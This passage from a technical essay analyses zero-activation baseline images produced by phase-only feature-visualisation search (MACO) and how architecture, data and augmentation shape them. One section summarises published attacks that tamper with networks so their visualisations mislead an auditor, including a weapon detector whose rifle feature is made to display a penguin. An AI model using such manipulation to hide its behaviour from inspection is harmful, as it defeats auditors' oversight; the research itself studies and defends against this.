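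Picard and colleagues take the magnitudes $r$ from MACO and replace the response to maximise with a quantity to minimise. With $f_\ell$ standing for the network up to the penultimate layer, the objective is

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi\; \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2, \qquad x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*})$$

The squared norm is the sum of the squared activations. The search proceeds as follows:

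1. Choose the phases at random.
2. Combine them with the magnitudes $r$ and apply the inverse transform to get an image.
3. Pass the image through the feature extractor to get the activations $h$, and add up their squares.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how each pixel affects this sum, and through the inverse transform to find how each phase affects it.
5. Change the phases in the direction that lowers the sum. The magnitudes and the network's weights stay the same.
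6. Return to step 2 and repeat for a set number of steps.

The row of four pixels gives a numerical example of one such step. Suppose the network has a single feature, $h = x_0 - x_2$, the first pixel minus the third. In terms of the phase, $h = 2\cos\varphi$, so the loss is $4\cos^2\varphi$.

| Quantity | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | 0.785 (π/4) | 1.185 |
| Pixels | (2.21, −0.21, 0.79, 1.21) | (1.88, −0.43, 1.12, 1.43) |
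| Activation | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Loss | 2.00 | 0.57 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is $(2.83, 0, -2.83, 0)$, so if each pixel could change freely, the search would darken the first, brighten the third and leave the others alone. Here only the phase $\varphi$ can change, so the search needs the gradient with respect to $\varphi$. Increasing $\varphi$ changes the pixels at the rate $(-0.71, -0.71, 0.71, 0.71)$, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a gradient of −4. With a step size of 0.1, the phase rises by 0.4. The second and fourth pixels also change, although they don't affect the feature, because they lie on the same wave.

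If the search continues, it approaches $\varphi = \pi/2$, where the pixels are $(1.5, -0.5, 1.5, 1.5)$ and the activation is zero. Maximising the same feature instead leads to $\varphi = 0$, where the pixels are $(2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and the activation is 2. These are the two images in the earlier table.

Maximising a class logit differs from this because a logit is one weighted sum of the activations, so a few strong features can raise it, and it usually has no known maximum at which to stop. The squared norm includes every activation and cannot fall below zero, so its final value shows how close the search came to zero. Each activation $h_j$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $2h_j$, so the search mainly reduces the most active features and may leave weak ones slightly active. A ReLU feature that is off contributes nothing unless a later step switches it on.

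Picard and colleagues liken their search to feature inversion, an application of MACO that looks for an image with the same activations as a given photograph. Their target activations are all zero, so the search requires a measure of distance. The angle between two lists of activations would not work because a list of zeros has no direction.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values and about half as many free phases, far more than the 2,048 penultimate activations of a ResNet50. If changing the phases can bring these activations to zero, many images may come close, and different random starts can lead to different images.

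### What fixed magnitudes rule out

Parseval's theorem connects the energy of an image, meaning the sum of its squared pixel values, to its magnitudes:

$$\sum_n x_n^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k r_k^2$$

For the row of four pixels, the right-hand side is $(16 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 7$, so the sum of squares is 7 whatever the phase. The coefficient for frequency zero fixes the mean at $4/4 = 1$. The variance is therefore always $7/4 - 1 = 0.75$, and the contrast is fixed too. A flat row of ones has a sum of squares of 4, so no value of $\varphi$ can produce it.

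A full-sized uniform grey image has zero magnitude at every frequency except the lowest, while an average photograph has some magnitude at every frequency. The zero-activation image must therefore contain as much contrast as $r$ prescribes, even if plain grey would activate the network less. Running a grey image through the same network and comparing the squared norm of its activations with that of the finished baseline would show whether grey does activate it less. This check would be useful because the restriction on magnitude is there to keep the search away from noise and has nothing to do with how empty the image is.

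The prescribed contrast is somewhat lower than a typical photograph's because MACO averages the magnitudes, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. If a wave has magnitude 1 in one photograph and 3 in another, the average is 2 and its square is 4, while the average of the squares is 5.

Fixed magnitudes also protect some content from removal. Consider a second feature for the four-pixel network, the strength of the alternation between neighbouring pixels:

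$$g = |x_0 - x_1 + x_2 - x_3|$$

This is the magnitude of the third coefficient. It equals 2 for every $\varphi$, and reversing the coefficient's sign would not change it. If $g$ were in the penultimate layer, the squared norm could never fall below 4. A real network may have similar features, which respond to the amount of fine texture regardless of its arrangement. The search can't reduce that amount, because it can only rearrange the texture. Networks differ in how much they rely on such features.

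Parseval's theorem applies only to the image as a whole, so changing the phase can still move contrast from one place to another. At $\varphi = 0$, all the contrast is in the first of the four pixels. The other three are all 0.5, so a crop of those three would be flat.

### Settings, and what happens after the inverse transform

Picard and colleagues built their baselines with the MACO code in Xplique but do not list the number of steps, the optimiser, the crops or the noise. The most likely values are the library's defaults, which DEEL, the French research project behind Xplique, documents in *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*. These defaults differ from the settings in the MACO paper, and the settings in Serre Lab's *Horama*, a second version of the code written for PyTorch, differ from both.

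| Setting | Fel and colleagues | Xplique | Horama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 256 | 256 | 1,000 |
| Optimiser | NAdam | NAdam | not listed |
| Learning rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Noise | uniform, −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Crop size, as a share of the image | 25% on average | from 50% down to 5% | 20% to 25% |
| Crops per step | not listed | 32 | 6 |
| Image size in pixels | 512 | 512 | 1,000 |
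| Range of pixel values | not listed | −1 to 1 | −2.5 to 2.5 |

NAdam is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each quantity it optimises. With a learning rate of 1.0, it takes large steps, changing each phase by around one radian (57 degrees) per step as long as the gradient keeps its direction. The search stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the activations have settled.

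The objective that Picard and colleagues published includes no crops or noise. If they kept the defaults, the search minimised the objective's average over noisy crops, and an image can have a low average but still activate the network when the network receives the whole image. A whole 512-pixel image must also be shrunk to fit a network with a 224-pixel input, which removes the finest waves and slightly lowers the contrast.

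An inverse transform can return any number, such as the −0.5 in the four-pixel example, but a network's inputs should be within the range of its training images. Xplique has an option for this range, and Serre Lab advises users to match it to the network's preprocessing. The step that brings the pixels into range comes after the inverse transform, so it can change the magnitudes that MACO fixed.

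Clipping shows the effect. Suppose that the four-pixel network accepts values from 0 to 2, so that anything outside becomes 0 or 2.

| Phase | Pixels after clipping | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| π/4 | (2, 0, 0.79, 1.21) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| π/2 | (1.5, 0, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.13 | 0.65 |

Before clipping, all three had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.87. After clipping, both values depend on the phase, so the search can partly control brightness and contrast. A smooth curve that compresses large values has a similar effect. It reduces contrast more in an image with a few extreme pixels than in one that spreads the same energy evenly, so the search could lower the contrast by concentrating the energy in a few pixels.

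Mixing colour channels can also loosen the constraint on the magnitudes. If the code optimises three abstract colour channels and then mixes them into red, green and blue, each red coefficient is a weighted sum of three complex numbers with separate phases. The magnitude of that sum depends on the phases, even though the magnitudes in the abstract channels are fixed. For example, two waves of strength 2 and 1 add up to a strength of 3 when their crests coincide and 1 when they oppose each other.

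These steps weaken the conclusion from Parseval's theorem but do not overturn it. The search could still produce a uniform grey only by pushing nearly all the contrast out of range or cancelling it between channels, which is unlikely with the magnitudes of a photograph. To measure how far a particular baseline departs from the constraint, one can apply the Fourier transform to the finished image, as the network receives it, and compare the resulting magnitudes with $r$.

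## How far one optimised image can be trusted

A search for zero activations ends with one image, although many others would usually have done as well. This is not much of a problem when the image is a filler for Deletion and Insertion, because it mainly has to produce the right activations, which anyone can check by running it through the network. But people may also look at the image to learn what the network treats as empty, as Picard and colleagues do when they compare networks. The image then has to be typical of all the images that would have satisfied the search, and a single run gives no evidence that it is.

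### Many images with the same activations

A ResNet50 condenses the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image into 2,048 penultimate activations. A linear map from four pixels to two activations shows what gets lost:

$$h_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_2 - x_3$$

Both activations are zero whenever the first three pixels are equal, and the fourth pixel has no effect. If 0 is black and 1 is white, the images $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 1, 0)$ both give zero activations, although they differ as much as possible in every pixel.

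A linear map from $n$ values to $m$ activations leaves at least $n - m$ independent directions in which the image can change without affecting the activations. For the sizes above, that is 148,480 directions. A ResNet50 acts like a linear map for small changes around almost any image, so the count also applies to it locally. Fixing the magnitudes removes about half of this freedom, but there are still about 73,000 more phases than activations.

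ReLU makes the set of solutions larger still. If the two activations are $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ and $\max(x_2 - x_3, 0)$, both are zero whenever $x_1 \le x_2 \le x_3$. Random pixel values satisfy this condition a sixth of the time, but almost never satisfy the linear one exactly. The solutions fill a region, and the gradient is zero inside it, so a search stops soon after entering, at a point that depends on where it started.

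In a ResNet50, exact zeros require all 2,048 features to be off at each of the 49 positions in the last feature map, a total of 100,352 conditions. An image that meets them all with some margin can change slightly in any direction and still meet them. However, such an image may not exist, especially with fixed magnitudes, and then the search can only come close.

A network can also assign an image to the intended class when the image doesn't resemble what people expect. Görgün and colleagues tested DeepInversion, a method that optimises a class logit together with statistics of the network's features. DenseNet121 assigned all of the resulting images to the intended class, but CLIP recognised only 10% of them, compared with 71% of photographs.

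### Different starts, different results

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that feature visualisation is generally not a convex problem. Gradient descent can therefore only be expected to find a local optimum, which may be worse than the best possible image.

The row of four pixels with one free phase $\varphi$ shows both consequences. With the single feature $x_0 - x_2$, the loss was $4\cos^2\varphi$, which is zero at $\varphi = \pi/2$ and $3\pi/2$. We can add a second feature, $\tfrac{1}{2}\max(x_1 - x_3, 0)$, which equals $\max(-\sin\varphi, 0)$.

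| Starting phase | Final phase | Final pixels | Loss with one feature | Loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and π | π/2 | (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0 |
| between π and 2π | 3π/2 | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 |

With one feature, the starting point determines where the dark pixel ends up, and both possible images are equally good. With two features, half of all random starts lead to an image that still activates the network, and no small change of phase improves it. This failure isn't visible in the image. Five independent starts would all fail only about 3% of the time, so repeating the search and keeping the image with the lowest loss is a useful precaution that takes little extra compute.

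### What to report with the image

Picard and colleagues expect their image to bring the activations to zero "by construction", but the search may not reach zero. Three checks would show how close the activations came.

| Check | What it would reveal | Do Picard and colleagues report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final norm, compared with the norms of photographs | whether the image is nearly inactive | no |
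| Several random starts | how much the image and its norm vary | no |
| All class logits of the finished image | whether any class still stands out | no, only mean logits for each baseline |

The scale of the activations is arbitrary, so a squared norm of 5 means little unless we know whether the typical value for photographs is, say, 8 or 800.

The logits show whether the remaining activations matter. Subtracting the head's bias $b$ from them leaves $Wh$, the part that comes from the image.

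An image's mean logit can be close to zero even when the network assigns a high probability to one class. If one class has a logit of 10 and the other 999 have logits of 0, the mean is 0.01, but the softmax gives the first class a probability of about 96%. Averaging the correct class's logit over a dataset does not reveal this if every photograph ends up as the same baseline image. If the classes are equally common, that average is then the mean of the image's 1,000 logits.

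### Networks that produce misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change the picture for a unit without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They showed that this is possible by adding a small circuit to Inception-V1, an older convolutional network. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts, and train a classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a large constant $k$, the circuit computes

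$$A = \max(D - kE,\, 0) + \max(F - k(1 - E),\, 0)$$

For a photograph, the classifier outputs $E = 1$, which suppresses the first term, and $A$ responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, it outputs $E = 0$, which suppresses the second term, and the search produces doughnuts. The classifier was right for 99.5% of held-out images, because the images produced by a search that starts from noise never look much like photographs. After Geirhos and colleagues used this method to rearrange the visualisations for the whole last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

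The other attack adds units that stay inactive for every natural image and become active only when activations rise far above their natural range. It made the optimised images for all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without affecting accuracy. A search for zero activations moves away from such high activations, so this attack would probably not affect it. The circuit could affect the search, because if it switched off the penultimate layer for every synthetic image, the random starting image would already count as empty.

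Both attacks add parts that an inspection of the architecture could find. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, a preprint that they have revised since, avoid this by fine-tuning the existing weights. In the region that the search is likely to cross, they train the unit's response to follow

$$f(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert q - q_t\rVert^2$$

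where $q$ is the image in the form in which the search optimises it, $q_t$ is a picture of the attacker's choice, and $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The gradient then points straight at $q_t$, and each step of size $\epsilon$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. If $\epsilon\gamma = 0.1$, less than 1% of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second loss term keeps the activations on real images close to their original values.

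Researchers tested an attack on feature visualisation using a weapon detector that they had deliberately trained to label assault rifles as harmless. Before the attack, the visualisation of the rifle feature showed a rifle, which could have alerted an auditor. Afterwards it showed a penguin, although the feature still distinguished rifles from other images as well as before. Over 100 independent runs, the visualisations had an average similarity of 0.88 to the chosen penguin picture, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Running the search from several random starts can therefore reveal instability, but it cannot rule out tampering, because every run may lead to the same planted picture.

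Changing the sign of the formula would give it a minimum at the chosen picture, as an attack on a zero-activation image requires. The attack would also have to control the whole penultimate layer, whereas Bareeva and colleagues manipulate one feature at a time. They do report preliminary evidence that their attack works against MACO. The risk is small for researchers who train their own networks but larger for an auditor who receives a network from someone else.

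Bareeva and colleagues defend against such attacks by looking at the photographs that activate a feature most. The attack hardly changed these for the rifle feature. Of all the images in the top 100 before or after it, 84% were in both lists. A similar check for a zero-activation image would be to list the photographs with the smallest penultimate norm and see whether the computed image has anything in common with them. The check is not conclusive, because *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack that changes both the synthetic pictures and the top photographs. Bareeva and colleagues object that this attack does not explicitly preserve the internal representations, so it may alter how the network works as well as how it appears to work.

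### Ordinary networks and the limits of an optimum

Geirhos and colleagues think tampering may rarely be plausible in practice, so they also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. Layer by layer, they compared its activations for visualisations of a class with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. The visualisations were made with the older method of Olah and colleagues, so MACO might do better. The test also can't be applied directly to baselines, because there is no class of empty photographs to compare them with.

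Geirhos and colleagues' theoretical result applies to any method that searches for the inputs that give a function its highest or lowest value. For neural networks in general, even a user who knows exactly what those inputs and values are cannot predict the function's value for other inputs, or tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum. In the worst case, no prediction beats guessing the midpoint.

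With pixel values between 0 and 1, the linear models $3x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 3x_2$ both have their minimum of 0 at $(0, 0)$ and their maximum of 4 at $(1, 1)$. For the input $(1, 0)$, however, the first gives 3 and the second gives 1. Someone who has seen only the extremes cannot tell which model they are dealing with, so they cannot predict its output for that input. In one overview of function types, only constant functions and linear functions of a single input allow accurate predictions from the extremes.

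Picard and colleagues respond to this work in their discussion of limitations. They see the problem as a risk that the optimiser will miss the best solution, and argue that their baseline still offers a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data. They also expect it to improve as feature visualisation advances. But the theorem assumes a perfect search, so a better optimiser would lower the final norm without showing which other images carry no content for the network.

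The theorem does little to weaken the case for using the image as a filler, however. A filler does not have to predict the network's response to other images, and its own activations are easy to measure. Picard and colleagues could have given a stronger answer on this point.

The choice among solutions can still affect a Deletion score, because most steps of the test mix the filler with a photograph. In the small ReLU network from above, the image $(1, 0.5, 0, 0)$ gives activations of $(0.5, 0.5)$, and both $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 1, 0)$ are perfect zero-activation images. Replacing the image's first pixel with that of the first filler changes the activations to $(0, 0.5)$, while using the second filler leaves them unchanged. So the test also needs several seeds, with a separate ranking of explanation methods for each. A range over seeds would also make the better trade-off that Picard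 and colleagues report more convincing.

### What people learn from the pictures

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether 323 people recruited online drew correct conclusions from ordinary visualisations. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit of Inception-V1, then two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part. They chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The two lead researchers also took the test as experts.

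| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that activate the unit strongly | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The visualisations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63% without any reference images.

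Fel and colleagues found a clearer benefit for MACO in their similar study of 174 people. Seeing the version without transparency, the one relevant to a baseline, multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with seeing no visualisation. The researchers had changed where the squares went after a pilot in which people with no visualisations were already right 83% of the time. No group saw photographs as references, so the study cannot show whether MACO's images are more informative than photographs. Participants also found the vision transformer harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

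Participants in these studies saw four or nine visualisations of each unit, which gave them some idea of what the solutions had in common. A reader who sees only one zero-activation image can't make that comparison. The studies also used pictures of what activates a single unit, not of what leaves a whole layer inactive. One could test zero-activation images by showing people several from different starts and asking which of two patches would leave the network less active. A control group that saw the photographs with the smallest penultimate-layer norms would show whether the optimised images help more than photographs do.

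## How architecture, training data and augmentation change the image

An image that leaves one network inactive may activate another. Picard and colleagues computed a zero-activation image for each of nine networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k (the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes), and the images differ visibly. They attribute the differences to architecture, training data and augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops, flips and colour shifts). But they did not vary each factor separately, so the comparison doesn't establish which of them matters.

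### The nine-network comparison

The search fixes the magnitudes, so the nine images should differ mainly in where their waves lie rather than in how much coarse or fine detail they contain. Picard and colleagues conclude that what counts as empty depends heavily on the network, and that no single image can be empty for every network.

If a vision transformer's image looks unlike a ResNet's, the architecture, training data or augmentation could be responsible. Vision transformers are often pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories, and are usually trained with stronger augmentation than older convolutional networks. The random starting phases could also be responsible, since two searches on the same network can end in different pictures. Even with only two options each for architecture, data and augmentation, there are eight combinations, so nine networks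 would barely cover them once, and published networks don't cover them evenly.

Even preprocessing can change how a picture looks. Some networks expect pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1. Suppose the search uses the same magnitudes for both, which gives both images a standard deviation of 0.2. Printing the second image requires rescaling its values to the range from 0 to 1, which halves the standard deviation to 0.1. The second picture then looks paler, although no learned feature caused the difference. Rescaling the magnitudes along with the pixel range would avoid this.

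The optimisation method also affects the image. Görgün and colleagues used MACO to visualise ImageNet classes on a ResNet50 and on ViT-L-32, a large vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, and found its patterns repetitive and hard to interpret on both. A repeated pattern in a zero-activation image may therefore come from the method, and a difference between two such patterns is hard to attribute to the networks.

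Some visible differences between these images mean very little. Shifting an image horizontally or vertically, and wrapping it around at the edges, changes the phases of its waves but not their magnitudes, so the search could have found the shifted copy instead. In a ResNet50, neighbouring positions in the last feature map are 32 pixels apart, and the network averages over all positions at the end. Apart from effects at the borders, a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels therefore leaves the penultimate activations almost unchanged. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 such versions, including the original, all about equally empty, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison would treat them as different images. A vision transformer adds a learned position code to every patch, so its response to a shifted copy can change more.

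Two different pictures can both be empty for both networks. Each is only one of many that would have satisfied the search, and the two sets of solutions may overlap. Nine networks with 2,048 penultimate activations each impose 18,432 conditions, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 75,000 free phases. This count gives no reason to rule out a common solution, though it does not prove that one exists, because the conditions are not linear. Minimising the sum of all nine activation norms, each divided by its typical value for photographs, would test this directly. For some architectures, however, no image can bring even one network's penultimate activations to zero.

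### What the final layers allow

Picard and colleagues apply the same objective to every network. Whether the objective can reach zero depends on the last few operations before the head, so one can work it out from the layer definitions without an experiment. The table gives the result for seven common networks, where "width" is the number of penultimate activations.

| Network | Last operations before the head | Width | Can the activations be zero? |
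|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | batch normalisation, ReLU, average over positions | 2,048 | yes, if every feature is off everywhere |
| DenseNet121 | batch normalisation, ReLU, average over positions | 1,024 | yes, if every feature is off everywhere |
| VGG19 | fully connected layer, ReLU | 4,096 | yes, if every unit is off |
| EfficientNet-B0 | batch normalisation, SiLU, average over positions | 1,280 | yes, but positive and negative values can also cancel |
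| ViT-B/16 | layer normalisation of one summary token | 768 | almost never |
| ConvNeXt-B | average over positions, layer normalisation | 1,024 | almost never |
| Swin-T | layer normalisation at each position, average over positions | 768 | nearly, if positions cancel |

"Yes" means only that the layer can output zeros, and there may be no image with fixed magnitudes that produces them. The table doesn't separate convolutional networks from transformers, because ConvNeXt-B is convolutional but its final layers put it with the vision transformer.

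In the first three networks, activations cannot go below zero, so the search moves towards a natural limit. In the original ResNet50, the last block adds its result to the previous block's output and then applies a ReLU. The previous block's output is never negative, so if a feature has a value of 0.4 there, the last block has to contribute −0.4 or less to bring it to zero. Reaching zero may therefore take the kind of suppression that Hesse and colleagues found.

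SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, computes $a/(1+e^{-a})$, which is slightly negative for every negative $a$ and has its minimum of about −0.28 at $a \approx -1.28$. An average of zero therefore does not mean that the feature is absent. With 49 positions, a value of 13 at one position is cancelled if the other 48 are all close to the minimum, so an image could contain a strong feature in one corner and still count as empty. Summing the squared activations at each position before averaging would prevent this.

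**Layer normalisation.** This operation subtracts the mean of a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. For a list $a$ of $D$ activations with mean $\bar a$ and variance $v$, the result is

$$u_j = \frac{a_j - \bar a}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{D} u_j^2 = D\,\frac{v}{v+\epsilon} \approx D$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Three lists of four activations show the effect:

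| Before | After | Sum of squares before | Sum of squares after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, −1) | (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) | 12 | 4 |
| (5, 5, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 52 | 4 |
| (0.03, 0.01, 0.01, −0.01) | (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) | 0.0012 | 4 |

With a width of 768, the norm after this step is always about $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. If this were the last step, the objective would have the same value for every image, so the search would have no gradient to follow and the final image would be little more than its random starting phases.

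Real networks then multiply each $u_j$ by a learned scale $\gamma_j$ and add a learned shift $\beta_j$, so the penultimate activations are $h_j = \gamma_j u_j + \beta_j$. These are all zero only if every $u_j$ equals $-\beta_j/\gamma_j$. Since the $u_j$ always sum to 0 and their squares sum to about $D$, the ratios $\beta_j/\gamma_j$ would have to meet the same two conditions. Nothing in training enforces this, so in general no image makes all the activations zero.

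How close the search can come is easiest to see if all scales have the same value $g$. Let $\bar\beta$ be the mean of the shifts and $s$ their standard deviation. The smallest possible norm then satisfies

$$\min \lVert h\rVert^2 = D\left(\bar\beta^2 + (g - s)^2\right)$$

and replacing $g - s$ with $g + s$ gives the largest. For a width of 768, a scale of 1 and a mean shift of zero, the limits are:

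| Standard deviation of the shifts | Smallest norm | Largest norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 0.1 | 24.9 | 30.5 |
| 0.5 | 13.9 | 41.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 55.4 |

When the shifts are small, the largest and smallest possible activation norms are similar. If $s = 0.1$, the activations with the smallest norm are $h = -9\beta$, so the logits are $b - 9W\beta$ rather than the head's bias $b$, and they may favour some classes over others. The argument that a zero-activation image leaves only the bias therefore doesn't apply to such a network.

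If the scales differ, the search can also lower the norm by shifting large normalised values to activations with small scales. Take four activations with scales $(1, 1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and no shifts. The normalised list $(1.41, -1.41, 0, 0)$ gives a squared norm of 4, while $(0, 0, 1.41, -1.41)$ gives 0.04. Minimising the norm therefore favours an image that produces the second list, even if larger weights in the head make up for the small scales, so that both images affect the logits equally.

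Measuring the activations before the normalisation doesn't help, because the search could greatly reduce their sum of squares without changing the network's output. The first and third rows of the table of lists, for example, have the same output, but their sums of squares differ by a factor of 10,000. It is better to read the scales and shifts from the network's file and compute the smallest possible norm before starting. The search could also aim for a target other than zero, such as the average activations over the training images, but that requires a new argument for why the target is empty.

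Swin-T, a transformer that works with small windows of the image, normalises the activations at each of 49 positions and then averages them. Without scales and shifts, each position has a norm of $\sqrt{D} \approx 27.7$. If the average cosine similarity between positions is $c$, the squared norm of the average over $P$ positions is $D\,(1 + (P-1)c)/P$. The norm is close to 27.7 for an image with the same texture everywhere, where $c$ is close to 1, and about 4 if the positions have unrelated activations, where $c$ is about 0. The search will therefore tend to fill the image with varied content, which is undesirable in an image meant to be empty.

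CLIP presents a similar problem because it learns by comparing images with captions using the angle between their vectors. It rescales both vectors to norm 1 first, so the image vector's original norm has no effect on the comparison.

The rest of the architecture may also matter. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reviews evidence that vision transformers withstand many adversarial perturbations and image corruptions, and that they differ from convolutional networks in their internal representations and use of spatial information. But based on a close study of Inception-V1, Olah and his collaborators have claimed that different convolutional networks form similar features even when trained on different tasks. If that is right, images made for two convolutional networks may be more interchangeable than they look. Neither line of work includes images made to silence a layer, so both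 are only indirect evidence.

### Training data

In a ResNet50V2, the training data help to set the threshold below which a feature is off. The batch normalisation before the last ReLU subtracts the feature's training mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 1$, the scale is 1 and the shift is −1, the feature is off for any raw value up to 3. If fine-tuning on images in which the feature is rarer lowers $\mu$ to 1 and changes nothing else, the threshold falls to 2. An image with a raw value of 2.5, which used to leave the feature off, now activates it at 0.5.

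Training data also affect which features a network learns. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. When a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet predicted one of the two classes, it predicted the shape's class 22% of the time, compared with about 96% for people. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which kept the outlines but made the texture useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, predicted the shape's class 81% of the time.

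A search for zero activations that fixes an image's Fourier magnitudes and changes only the phases can remove shape more easily than texture, because outlines depend on many waves lining up. Networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet rely more on shape than those trained on ordinary ImageNet. The search should therefore reach a lower activation norm on them, relative to their norm for photographs. The difference may be small, because many textures also depend on phase, such as brick walls, which no longer look like bricks when their phases are scrambled.

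Several of the nine networks may carry features learned from data other than ImageNet-1k, since some were fine-tuned. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K learns to separate thousands of categories that the final head does not need, and some of those features may survive fine-tuning. The squared norm counts all features equally, including those the head does not use. For example, if the head gives one penultimate activation a weight of 2 and ignores another, the squared norm still gives both the same weight.

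| Activations | Squared norm | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |

The first image leaves the logit exactly at the bias, but the search selects the second because of a feature that the network no longer uses for its answer. Two networks with similar outputs could therefore get different baselines if they learned different features before fine-tuning.

*In or Out?* (2023) gives some reason to expect that pretraining changes the penultimate layer. It compares eleven methods for detecting images unlike the training data, across many architectures and training schemes. Pretraining on larger datasets generally helped, particularly for methods that use penultimate-layer activations, but the type of pretraining also had a strong effect. The study measures only how well those activations separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so its results don't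 show how much pretraining would change an image optimised to produce zero activations.

### Augmentation

Augmentation trains a network to predict the same label when an image is changed in certain ways. If such a change also barely affects the penultimate activations, applying it to a zero-activation image produces another image whose activations are about as close to zero. For example, after training with random horizontal flips, the mirror image should be nearly as empty as the original. According to Fel and colleagues, augmentation made one vision transformer insensitive to hue. If hue makes little difference to a network, the colours of its zero-activation image are largely accidental, and interpreting them would be a mistake.

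Augmentation can also change which frequencies a network depends on. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) measured this by adding one wave at a time to test images and recording the network's error rate. An ordinarily trained network was robust to the lowest frequencies but sensitive to higher ones. Training with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies, but they did worse on corruptions concentrated at low frequencies, such as fog and reduced contrast.

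A feature that responds to one coarse and one fine wave shows what this could mean for a baseline. Let $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ be the phases of the two waves, and suppose the activation is

$$h = 2\cos\varphi_1 + c\cos\varphi_2$$

with $c = 1$ after ordinary training and $c = 0.02$ after training with noise.

| Phases (coarse, fine) | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60°, 180° | 0 | 0.98 |
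| 90°, 0° | 1 | 0.02 |
| 90°, 90° | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the coarse wave still contributes 1, and the fine wave cancels it in the ordinary network. In the network trained with noise, the fine wave can offset at most 0.02, so the search has to move the coarse wave to within about half a degree of 90°. The position of the fine wave then hardly matters. Training with noise should therefore make the coarse structure of a baseline more informative and its fine texture more arbitrary.

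Feature visualisation offers some support for this. According to Fel and colleagues, the high-frequency patterns that fill unconstrained visualisations are less common for networks trained to resist adversarial examples. But these visualisations maximise a response, and the same may not hold when the search lowers every activation in a layer.

*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) is an augmentation that combines the phase of one training image with the amplitude (the magnitude) of another and keeps the label of the image that supplied the phase. The network therefore learns to ignore changes in magnitude and to recognise objects by phase. For such a network, fixing the magnitudes, as MACO does, should restrict the search very little, because the search can still change nearly everything the network uses. Comparing the final norms of a network trained with this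 method and one trained without it would show how much the restriction matters.

Other augmentations expose the network to particular fillers during training. Random erasing replaces a rectangle of a training photograph, often with noise, and leaves the label unchanged. The network learns that a patch of noise inside a photograph is weak evidence about the class, which may make noise a better filler for parts of an image. It does not learn how to classify an image that is entirely noise, because every training image still contains part of the original photograph.

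In *DeiT III*, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) trained vision transformers with a simpler recipe that makes one of three changes to each photograph at random: turning it grey, blurring it or solarising it (inverting its bright pixels). The label again stays the same, but here the whole photograph remains recognisable. The network learns to classify blurred photographs, so blurring may be a particularly poor way to remove content for it. It probably also depends less on colour and fine detail, so both would be less constrained in its zero-activation image.

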